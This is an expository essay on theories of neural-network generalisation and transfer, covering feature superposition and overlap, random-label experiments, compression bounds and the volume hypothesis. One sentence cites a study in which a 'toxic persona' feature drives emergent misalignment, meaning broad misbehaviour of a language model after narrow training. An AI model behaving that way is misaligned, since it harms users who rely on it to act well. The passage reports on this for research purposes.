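# Why neural networks generalise, and whether overlapping features that mirror the data explain transfer

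## What has to be explained, and the explanations on offer

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training sets these weights by gradient descent, which runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions, the network does well on the training examples, as expected. It usually also does well on examples it was not trained on, and sometimes on kinds of input or whole tasks that were absent from training. Researchers disagree about why networks generalise in these ways.

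One proposal starts from how networks store what they have learned. A layer of a network often represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, so some of their representations have to overlap. If the representations of two properties that go together in the data overlap, training on one will change the network's behaviour on the other, and may improve it. Several rival explanations don't rely on overlap, and at least one treats it as a drawback.

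### Generalisation and two kinds of transfer

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using ten thousand photographs. If it also gets new photographs from the same collection right, it *generalises*, meaning that it performs well on new examples from the same source as its training data. If it can also tell cats from dogs in pencil drawings, that is *transfer* to new inputs, because the task is the same but the source is different. If the network is then trained on twenty labelled photographs of foxes and wolves and does better than a network starting from scratch, that is transfer to a new task. In general, transfer is the effect that learning on one kind of input or task has on performance on another, and it can make that performance better or worse.

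An explanation of one of these need not explain the others. The cat-and-dog network might have learned that the dogs in this collection are mostly outdoors and the cats mostly on sofas. That would explain both its success on new photographs from the collection and its failure on drawings with no background. More generally, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but can compute their outputs in different ways and so behave differently outside the training distribution. A theory that predicts low error on the original source may therefore predict nothing about drawings or foxes.

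### Features, directions and overlap

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of *m* numbers, its activations, which is a point in *m*-dimensional space. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "is written in French". This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and work with one that they admit is slightly circular, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron.

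The usual working assumption is that each feature *i* has a *feature direction* w_i in this space, and that the activations h are a sum of the directions, each multiplied by the strength f_i with which its feature is present:

h = f_1·w_1 + f_2·w_2 + … + f_d·w_d

A layer with only two dimensions can be pictured as a flat sheet of paper. Two arrows of length one, drawn from the centre with one pointing right and the other straight up, are orthogonal (at right angles), so moving along one does not move you along the other. No third arrow on the sheet can be at right angles to both, so five arrows cannot all be orthogonal. Spacing them evenly puts neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart, with their tips at the corners of a regular pentagon.

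Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions, and the networks kept more features when the features were rarer. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

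The *overlap* of two features is the inner product of their directions, ⟨w_i, w_j⟩. For arrows of length one, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are orthogonal, and negative if they are more than 90° apart. In the pentagon, each feature has an overlap of about 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and about −0.81 with each of the two arrows opposite. The table of overlaps for all pairs is called the *overlap matrix*, or Gram matrix.

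Overlap matters as soon as something tries to read a feature back. The simplest way to read feature *i* is to take the inner product of the activations with w_i, which gives

⟨w_i, h⟩ = f_i·⟨w_i, w_i⟩ + (the sum of f_j·⟨w_i, w_j⟩ over all other features *j*)

The sum in brackets is *interference*, the contribution of other active features to this one's reading. If only the first arrow of the pentagon is active, at strength 1, the five readings in order around the ring are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four should be zero. A network can remove these errors by subtracting a little from every reading and then setting negative numbers to zero, though this also weakens the true reading. This works while features are rare enough that two are seldom active at once.

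*Superposition* occurs when a layer represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions, so that some feature directions must overlap. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, require both that the directions overlap and that some decoder can recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance. Single neurons can respond to several unrelated features without superposition. In an example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, two features have orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, so both neurons respond to both features even though the directions have zero overlap.

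Shi and colleagues also review a lower bound on total overlap. For *d* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the squared overlaps, added up with each pair counted twice, come to at least d(d − m)/m. For five directions in a plane that is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly. A layer with more features than dimensions cannot get rid of its overlap without dropping or shrinking features. The bound does not determine which features overlap with which.

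### The hypothesis as four claims

The idea that overlap could be useful is older than the word superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes a hypothetical network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. The network stores this fact by changing the connections leading out of the pattern of activity that stands for chimpanzees. If the pattern for gorillas is similar, its effects change too, making the network more likely to infer that gorillas like onions. Hinton and colleagues saw that using orthogonal patterns would remove this generalisation along with the interference. On their account the two are the same effect, which people call interference when the items are unrelated.

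A network can learn the similar patterns, so nobody has to choose them by hand. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* describes a network that does this when trained on a set of propositions about the concepts. The similarity also doesn't have to be visible in the raw input. In *Does generalization in infant learning implicate abstract algebra-like rules?*, McClelland and Plaut argue that a new input must activate some of the units that earlier training adjusted, but that this overlap can arise inside the network.

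Applied to feature directions, the idea becomes the structured-superposition hypothesis. It bundles together four claims that need separate evidence:

1. Features overlap.
2. The overlaps follow the data: features that are related there, for instance because they occur together, get related directions. Superposition with this property is *structured superposition*.
3. The overlaps carry learning from one feature to another.
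4. Transfer gets worse if the overlaps are removed.

It is easy to slide from one to the next. On the standard account of superposition, directions overlap only because the layer has run out of room, in which case the size of any particular overlap should mean nothing. That features overlap is then no reason to think that the overlaps follow the data. But in real models they often seem to, as Apollo Research's *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points out: in language models the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, and maps of feature directions show related features grouped together. (The "sae" of the title is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to split activations into many rarely active directions. Researchers use it to estimate the features of a trained model, for which no list exists.)

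Overlaps that mirror the data might still have no effect on transfer. Prieto and colleagues find that overlap can help a small network reconstruct words that tend to appear together, but the network was trained on reconstruction, and the experiment involves no new task. Overlaps might also contribute to transfer without being necessary for it, if the network could transfer the same learning in another way. This last possibility is the hardest to exclude, because removing overlap from a crowded layer requires widening the layer or losing features, and either change could itself alter transfer. Shi and colleagues found no general result in the literature showing that superposition improves generalisation, sample efficiency or performance on inputs from a new source.

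### One training step, worked through

Algebra shows, at least in the simplest case, that overlap can carry learning from one feature to another. A *readout* is a simple, usually linear, map from a layer's activations to an answer. A linear readout with weights v, one for each dimension, gives the answer ⟨v, h⟩ when the activations are h. If only feature *i* is active in a training example, at strength 1, the activations are w_i and the answer is ⟨v, w_i⟩. If the right answer is t, the error is e = t − ⟨v, w_i⟩.

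With the loss set at half the squared error, its gradient with respect to v is −e·w_i. Gradient descent with step size η moves against the gradient, so the new weights are v + η·e·w_i. Now put in a different input, with only feature *j* active. The answer used to be ⟨v, w_j⟩, and it is now ⟨v, w_j⟩ + η·e·⟨w_i, w_j⟩. It has changed by

η · e · ⟨w_i, w_j⟩

although feature *j* appeared nowhere in the training example. With orthogonal directions the change is zero.

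An example using the pentagon shows whether this helps or hurts. v starts at zero, so every answer is 0, and η is 0.5. The right answer for feature *i* is +1, so the error is 1, and one step moves the answer for *i* to 0.5. The right answer for each of the other features is either +1 or −1, so their errors also have size 1 before the step.

| Position of feature *j* | Overlap with *i* | Answer for *j* after the step | Size of error if the right answer is +1 | Size of error if the right answer is −1 |
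|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour in the pentagon | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Far side of the pentagon | −0.81 | −0.40 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Orthogonal (needs another dimension) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Training on *i* moves a neighbour that needs the same answer partway towards it, even without training on that neighbour. A neighbour that needs the opposite answer moves away from it by the same amount. When the overlap is negative, the neighbour that needs the same answer gets worse and the one that needs the opposite answer improves. With further training on *i* alone, the answer for *i* approaches 1, while the answer for its neighbour levels off at 0.31.

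Strictly, the errors have to agree, and the right answers matter only through their effect on the errors. If the network already had feature *j* right, a push along w_j in either direction makes it wrong. Overlap can therefore cause forgetting, though the amount varies a good deal. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a series of artificial tasks with known features, and tracked the length of each feature's direction as new tasks came in. The features that faded most had short directions and heavy overlap. Features with long directions persisted even when they overlapped with many others. So heavy overlap alone does not predict damage, at least to the representation, which is what they measured.

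The derivation holds the feature directions fixed and trains only the readout, whereas in a full network every layer changes. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives the corresponding result for a full network. To a first approximation, a training step on one input changes the prediction on another in proportion to the inner product of the model's gradients at the two inputs. This inner product is called the empirical neural tangent kernel, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) treats it as a measure of how similar the two inputs are to the model. If only the readout trains, the kernel reduces to the inner product of the two sets of activations, which gives the formula above. Otherwise the weights of the other layers add their own terms, so two inputs can affect each other strongly even when their features are orthogonal in the layer being studied.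 The derivation therefore shows that feature overlap can make training on one input change the prediction on another, but how much of the effect in a real network comes from that overlap is an empirical question.

### A shared feature is something else

There is a second complication, and it causes more confusion than the first. Real inputs have many active features. Write f_i for the feature strengths in one input and g_i for those in another. The inner product of the two sets of activations, which governs how far a readout carries learning from one to the other, splits into two parts:

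⟨h, h′⟩ = (the sum of f_i·g_i·⟨w_i, w_i⟩ over all features) + (the sum of f_i·g_j·⟨w_i, w_j⟩ over all pairs of different features)

The first part comes from *shared features*, which are features active in both inputs. Only the second part comes from overlap between different features. If a network has one feature for "insult" that is active for both English and French insults, then training on English insults affects its response to French ones through the first part, even if all the feature directions in the layer are orthogonal.

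Hinton and colleagues argue that their example works only if the patterns for all the apes share an identical part, rather than just being similar. Suppose a network has learned that chimpanzees like onions, and then learns that gibbons and orangutans do not. It should now treat the liking as specific to chimpanzees. The shared part makes this possible, because training on gibbons and orangutans removes the link between that part and liking onions, and leaves the link with the part of the pattern that is specific to chimpanzees.

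The same activations can often fit both descriptions. Let "ape", "chimpanzee marks" and "gorilla marks" be three orthogonal directions of length one. A chimpanzee activates the first two and a gorilla the first and third. One researcher might report two features, "chimpanzee" and "gorilla", whose directions have a cosine of 0.5. Another might report three features that don't overlap, one of which the two animals share. Both would calculate the same change from a training step on the readout. Many studies report only similar activations, which are not enough to separate the two accounts. To do that, researchers have to intervene, for example by deleting the "ape" direction and checking whether the onion fact disappears for every ape at once.

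Like overlap, a shared feature does not guarantee transfer. *PULSE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a worked example in a language model's prompt is useful. Of the features active in exactly two of its four datasets, 44% counted in favour of usefulness in one and against it in the other. Of those active in all four, 75% counted in favour in some datasets and against in others. Assigning the signs at random would give 50% and 87.5%, so the signs agreed only slightly more often than chance.

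### The rivals

Four other explanations compete with structured superposition, or sit alongside it.

Explanations based on simplicity and compression attribute generalisation to the function the network learns. Trained networks tend to settle on simple functions among the many that fit the data (the *simplicity bias*), and simple functions are more likely to hold for new examples, an idea that compression bounds turn into guarantees. Explanations based on optimiser bias attribute generalisation to the training procedure, where the starting point, the step size and penalties such as *weight decay* (which penalises large weights) steer gradient descent towards some of the solutions that fit the data. A third explanation is *factorised representation*, in which independent properties lie along orthogonal directions and add up. On this account, a network trained on red squares and blue circles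 succeeds on a red circle because it represents "red" and "circle" separately. The shared-feature explanation attributes generalisation to single features that serve many kinds of input. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) reports that a "toxic persona" feature has the strongest control over the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can produce in a language model.

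Simplicity and optimiser bias are separate explanations, though they are easily confused. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistical models that include neural networks, in which simplicity matters even without an optimiser. In Bayesian inference from *n* examples, a solution's score (lower is better) is roughly n·ℓ + λ·log n, where ℓ is its average loss and λ measures its complexity. The loss term grows much faster than the complexity term, so a simple, slightly inaccurate solution can beat an accurate, complicated one when there are few examples, but not when there are many. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, however, and may find different solutions from those the formula favours, in which case the difference is due to the optimiser.

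Both of these explanations are compatible with the idea that learning transfers through overlapping features. They address why training ends at one solution rather than another, and a solution with structured overlaps might be the simple one, or the one that weight decay leads to. Factorised representations offer a more direct alternative. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note, Olah (2023) attributes generalisation to unfamiliar combinations to composition, in which independent features combine freely, and argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. A layer of *m* on-off neurons has about 2^m states. Features that combine freely need a state for every combination, so the layer can represent at most *m* of them, but it can represent exponentially many items that never combine. Olah allows for mixtures of the two when only a few features are active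 at once, so the conflict is a matter of degree. The two views still suggest different results for a network with less overlap. It should handle new combinations at least as well if they depend on orthogonal directions, but worse if they depend on structured overlap.

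## Image classifiers that can fit random labels

In 2016, the usual explanation of generalisation was that networks could not fit arbitrary data. A network that can represent only fairly regular functions is unlikely to fit thousands of training examples by luck, so a good fit is a sign that it has found a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard image classifiers on data with no pattern.

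Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network once on the true labels and once on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one. A photograph of a frog might carry the label "truck", and it kept that label throughout training. The architecture and the training settings stayed the same. These are the results without weight decay or any other explicit regulariser:

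| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing that carried over to new photographs. Yet they fitted the training set almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels with no adjustment of the settings.

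The network's size and the optimiser are the same in both columns, so neither can explain on its own why the gap between training and test accuracy is 14 points in one and 90 in the other. This was a problem for the theory of the time, which bounded the gap by the capacity of the whole class of functions a network can represent. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is defined by how well the class can fit random labels. If the class can fit them perfectly, the bound is trivial.

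Explicit regularisers explain only part of why these networks generalise. Weight decay and random cropping together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, which leaves most of its success unexplained. On ImageNet, regularisers raised test accuracy by 18 percentage points, but the network still fitted 91% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay on. AlexNet with weight decay was an exception and failed to converge on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks fitted all of them, right and wrong, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. So a network can memorise exceptions and learn a general pattern at the same time.

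Networks began to fit the data sooner when the images were random pixels than when they were real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that photographs of the same category resemble each other, which makes it harder to attach unrelated labels to them. The training-step formula predicts this, since a step on one frog photograph also changes the network's outputs for similar ones. But Zhang and colleagues did not examine the networks' features in this experiment, so the effect could come equally well from shared features or overlapping ones.

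### Why a short description limits the gap

The function a network learns might distinguish the two cases even if the network's size does not. A rule that sorts photographs by the shapes in them could have a much shorter description than a list of 50,000 arbitrary labels. The compression account of generalisation starts from this difference, and part of that account has been proved.

If someone picks a single function before seeing the training data, its training error is an average over *n* random examples, and its test error is the value that average approaches as *n* grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the training error is below the test error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).

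Training, however, picks a function after seeing the data, from an enormous number of candidates, and some of them will fit by luck. The remedy is to divide up the permitted risk of error, δ, in advance. Fix a binary language for describing functions, in which no description is the beginning of another, and give a function with a *K*-bit description the share δ·2^(−K). In any such language the shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all the functions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

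test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The idea is older than its current use in deep learning. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) traces a recent version to a 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. For n = 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows.

| What the description contains | K, in bits | Largest possible gap |
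|---|---|---|
| A very short rule | 350 | 0.05 |
| A longer rule | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 random ten-class labels | about 166,000 | 1.07 |
| Every weight of the small Inception network, at 32 bits each | about 53 million | 19 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last two rows carry no information. This is the right result for the random labels, because the true gap there is about 0.9. The last row shows that writing out the weights gives far too long a description of a network. The account works only if the network's function, or one that behaves almost identically, has a much shorter description.

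PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this one. They replace the language with a prior, which is a probability distribution over weight settings fixed before training. They also replace *K* ln 2 with a measure of how much the distribution after training differs from the prior. A *K*-bit description corresponds to a prior probability of 2^(−*K*), so a function counts as simple if the prior gives it a high probability.

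The bound does not explain why training should end at a function with a short description when the same network could store a list. The simplicity bias helps explain this. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that the bias is present before any training. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. If one draws the weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity.

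### Gradient descent or the volume of good solutions

If simple functions take up most of the space of weights, gradient descent may have little to do with generalisation. According to the *volume hypothesis*, the weight settings that fit the training data and generalise well occupy far more of that space than those that fit and generalise badly, so nearly any method that fits the data will also generalise well. The opposing view is that gradient descent finds unusual solutions that a blind search would miss.

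When a linear model has more weights than training examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data, and the optimiser determines which one is found. Zhang and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a few random examples, finds the setting with the smallest norm (the overall size of the weights) if it starts from zero. This solution depends on the training inputs only through their inner products with one another. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm fit had a test error of just 1.2% without regularisation. But a small norm doesn't fully explain generalisation even in linear models, since a preprocessing step halved the error while raising the norm from about 220 to 390.

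Researchers have tried training real networks without gradient descent. The simplest alternative is guess-and-check, which redraws all the weights at random until the network fits the training set. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that with few training examples this reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and colleagues, 2024) attributes the result to the way the network's weights translate into functions. The result could be reproduced with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

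Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also used small training sets but reached a different conclusion. They attributed Chiang's result to details of the initialisation and the loss. In their experiments, making the networks wider improved the solutions found by SGD but not the random ones, so they concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Making the networks deeper hurt both kinds of solution about equally, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

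All of this concerned tiny training sets (at most 32 examples in Peleg and Hein's case), because guess-and-check becomes impossibly slow as the data grow. Pakman and colleagues got further by counting solutions instead of waiting to hit one. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and a method from statistical physics, the Wang–Landau algorithm, to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings and makes a combination less likely to be visited again each time the walk reaches it. Once the walk visits all combinations equally often, the corrections it needed give the relative number of settings in each. Among settings that fit the training set perfectly, the counts have a sharp peak, and a randomly chosen fit will almost certainly have the test accuracy at that peak. For their basic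 network on MNIST, the comparison with SGD was:

| Training images | Typical random fit | SGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 points |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 points |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 points |

The difference shrank in most of their other comparisons too, though for a deeper network it rose slightly between 300 and 600 images. This shrinking would reconcile Peleg and Hein with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used more data and found typical solutions about as good as those from SGD. On MNIST, gradient descent on the full training set did better than SGD in all nine comparisons, so the advantage of gradient training here does not seem to come from the randomness of SGD's small batches. But 600 images is far fewer than 50,000, and networks with two-valued weights are unusual, so we can only guess whether the remaining difference would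 vanish.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study matrix factorisation, a simplified network whose task is to reconstruct a matrix from a few measurements. They prove that guess-and-check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than drawing weights without looking at the training data. They also prove that, with linear activations and suitably normalised weights, guess-and-check improves with depth and becomes perfect in the limit. Gradient descent did well throughout in their experiments. So generalisation requires something like gradient descent in some cases but not in others.

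Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give the strongest theoretical case so far for volume. Their learner is deliberately crude: it picks a setting uniformly at random from all those that fit the data, to within a small tolerance. Suppose that a small network of width *w* and depth *d* would suffice to compute the true labels, but that the network in use has a larger width *W* and depth *D*. There are a great many ways to embed the small network in the larger one without changing its output by much. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo and colleagues, 2024) had already used this kind of counting for weights restricted to a discrete set. With continuous weights, an exact copy of the small network has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang show that the copies survive small changes to every weight and together fill a substantial region. The error of a random fit is then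 at most of the order of

w·d·W·D / n

up to logarithmic factors and a constant. The larger network has roughly W²·D weights, so when *w* and *d* are small, the bound grows more slowly than the number of weights as the network gets wider. In effect, the complexity of the task partly stands in for the complexity of the network.

The theorem describes a learner that nobody can feasibly run. Its constant also grows with the number of input values, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so it is unlikely to give a useful figure for the networks Zhang and colleagues trained. The extension to corrupted labels is also informative in a qualitative way. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error approaches W·ε for large training sets, ignoring logarithmic factors. A random fit of a narrow network can therefore still have low error when a few labels are wrong, but the bound becomes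 trivial when the labels are completely random.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) points out that the volume hypothesis allows good solutions to sit in small regions, as long as there are many such regions. Pakman and colleagues doubt that volume is a basic explanation at all. Whether a solution generalises depends on the true labels, so observing that generalising solutions are common is not an explanation. An explanation must add that networks favour simple functions and that the true labels follow a simple function.

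Even if random networks are biased towards simple functions, training may not preserve that bias. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, varying only the scale of its random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, every version reached at least 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with small starting weights to 58.6% with large ones. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the gap in test accuracy was only 4.3 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with larger steps, weight decay and augmented images eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

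Das and colleagues did not compare these networks with random fits, so their result does not measure volume. But it shows that how a network reaches a fit can matter a great deal on a full-sized dataset. The architecture probably supplies much of the simplicity bias, and the training recipe determines how much of that bias remains in the final network.

### Fragile measures and a missing theorem

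A measure of simplicity that explains generalisation should change when, and only when, generalisation does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many popular measures fail this test, including the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route through the network. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With SGD, the path norm began at around 100,000 and fell as they added training data. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate lowered it to around 0.1, and reducing Adam's learning rate raised it above 100,000 again, while the test error barely changed.

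The optimiser affects which solution training reaches, so one could object that a measure ought to respond to it. Zhang and Louis agree when the network's predictions change, but they object to measures that respond to changes in the weights that leave the predictions the same. For example, they prove that in networks with normalisation layers, a run with an exponentially growing learning rate can make the same predictions as ordinary training at every step. The weights in that run become enormous, and so does any measure based on their size.

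Compression bounds have a different weakness. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) obtained some of the tightest bounds for deep networks by heavily compressing the networks, which makes them less accurate. Zhang and Louis found that most of the resulting bound is the compressed network's training error, which rises towards its test error as the training set grows. The complexity term hardly changes with the amount of data on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Such a bound can be close to the true error without identifying its cause, since the original network makes almost no training errors.

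Zhang and Louis do find one bound that works well. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, which is closely related to the success rate of guess-and-check. On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it ranks the datasets correctly by difficulty and tracks the effect of wrong labels. However, they calculate it using a Gaussian process, an approximation for extremely wide networks that leaves out feature learning. They concede that the bound therefore cannot detect the effects of the optimiser. If a bound that leaves out learned features can follow test error this well, then good test accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence for any theory about how features are arranged, including structured superposition.

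Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the appeal to simplicity. Classical learning theory has a theorem that connects simplicity to generalisation, but it concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models. If the class as a whole has a limited capacity to fit data, training error is a reliable guide to test error for every model in it, however complicated the individual models are. Modern networks do not form a simple class in this sense, as the random labels showed. Explanations of their success therefore rely on the simplicity of the particular model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that.

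The *K*-bit bound looks like a counterexample because it applies to individual functions. They answer that bounds of this type are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be simple under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. The derivation above supports this, because it allows a language in which a frog detector needs a billion bits and some bizarre rule needs ten. The bound would still be true, but useless for photographs. It is informative only when the language suits the data, and one has to choose the language before seeing the data.

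Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible reasons why real data should suit the functions that networks find simple, without endorsing any. The world might be simple, though that is a large metaphysical claim to base on the success of image classifiers. People might collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or the assumption might hold only in particular domains, each of which needs its own justification. Their objection doesn't invalidate the bound, but it implies that a good part of the explanation lies in the data rather than the network. The random-label experiment supports this view, because replacing the labels removed the pattern without changing the network, and generalisation disappeared.

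### Predicting which feature a network will use

A compression account would be more convincing if it could predict something that nobody had built into it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use it to predict which of several features a network will rely on, and how this changes with the amount of training data. They assume that a network behaves as if it were minimising the total cost of describing the training labels:

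total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × (average bits per example to correct its predictions)

Here *N* is the number of training examples. The trade-off resembles the one in the Bayesian score from singular learning theory. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 200 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits per example to correct its errors, and a rule based on shape takes 5,000 bits, plus 0.1 bits per example. The shape rule needs 4,800 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits per example, so its total is smaller only when there are more than 12,000 examples.

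Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, using modified images. The shape of the digit determined the answer. Its colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark at the edge of the image was more predictive than colour, but using it required memorising many patterns. To measure how complex each feature was, they trained networks on data in which only that feature was informative, and added up the extra prediction error before the network learned to use it. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from a few examples.

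They then trained new networks on images that contained competing features, and recorded the dataset size at which one feature overtook another in importance. Across different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory allows, since it considers only rules that use one feature at a time. (Networks trained on modular addition also switch from memorising to a general rule, but in the course of training on a fixed dataset.)

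This partly answers the objection about the choice of language, because the network's own speed of learning determines how complex each feature is taken to be. It also makes the result less surprising than it may look. The theory predicts networks' behaviour from measurements on similar networks, so it shows that how easily features are learned separately predicts which one a network will use when they compete. It does not explain why one feature is easier to learn than another, and the arrangement of feature directions could be part of the reason.

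### From new examples to new tasks

All the bounds above assume that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, and a short rule may fail elsewhere. In Marty and colleagues' experiments, the colour rule works only while colour and label are correlated. More data first made networks switch from colour to shape, which helps on images from a new source. But where the watermarks were informative, still more data made them switch from shape to watermarks, which are useless if the new source has different ones. Compression can therefore predict success or failure on new inputs only if we already know which features will remain reliable.

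Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a network already trained on varied data may need fewer additional bits to describe the solution to a new task. If earlier training reduces the description from 10,000 bits to 1,000, the *K*-bit bound is 0.26 with 5,000 labelled examples instead of 50,000. The bound is valid as long as the earlier training did not use the new task's data, because the pretrained network then acts as a language fixed in advance. A misleading earlier task could also make the description longer, and transfer would then be negative.

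That measures how much a network gains from earlier training, but it doesn't show where the gain comes from. The description could be shorter because both tasks use the same feature, or because the new task's features overlap with ones the network has already learned to use. It could also be shorter because earlier training made the features easier to read out, even if they are orthogonal. The bound is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires a network whose features researchers can identify and measure.

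## Small networks with unrelated features: overlap as noise

If researchers generate the data themselves, they know what the features are and can measure every overlap. Elhage and colleagues did this with the small networks described earlier, which packed five features into two dimensions. In most of their experiments the features are independent, so knowing that one is active gives no information about the others. The overlaps in these experiments don't reflect relations in the data, and exist only because the layer has fewer dimensions than features. These experiments are therefore a baseline for judging what structure in the data adds.

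### Storing and reading back

Each input is a list of *d* feature strengths, f_1 to f_d. Each feature is active with a small probability *p*, and its strength is then a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its strength is zero. The network has to reproduce the list after compressing it into a layer of only *m* dimensions. The layer's activations are h = Wf, where the columns of the matrix W are the feature directions. The network reads each feature back by taking the inner product of h with that feature's direction. Together these readings are WᵀWf, where WᵀW is the overlap matrix. The network then adds a bias b_i to each reading and sets negative results to zero (ReLU).

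The output is therefore ReLU(WᵀWf + b). The loss is the squared difference between input and output, summed over the features, with each feature weighted by its importance. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss.

Without the ReLU, it never pays to store more than *m* features. Elhage and colleagues show that the loss then behaves roughly like

(the sum of (1 − |w_i|²)² over all features) + (the sum of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² over all pairs of different features)

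when the features are equally important. Storing a feature at full length reduces the first sum, but any overlap adds to the second, and beyond *m* features the cost is at least as large as the gain.

The ReLU makes some overlaps harmless by setting negative readings to zero. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every overlap is −0.5. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

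### The switch from dropping to packing

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and always output the other's average, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = f_1 − f_2. Storing both reproduces them exactly unless both are active, in which case each output is too low by the smaller of the two strengths. For equally important features, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 for dropping one and p²/3 for storing both.

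| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if the network drops one feature | Loss if it packs both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

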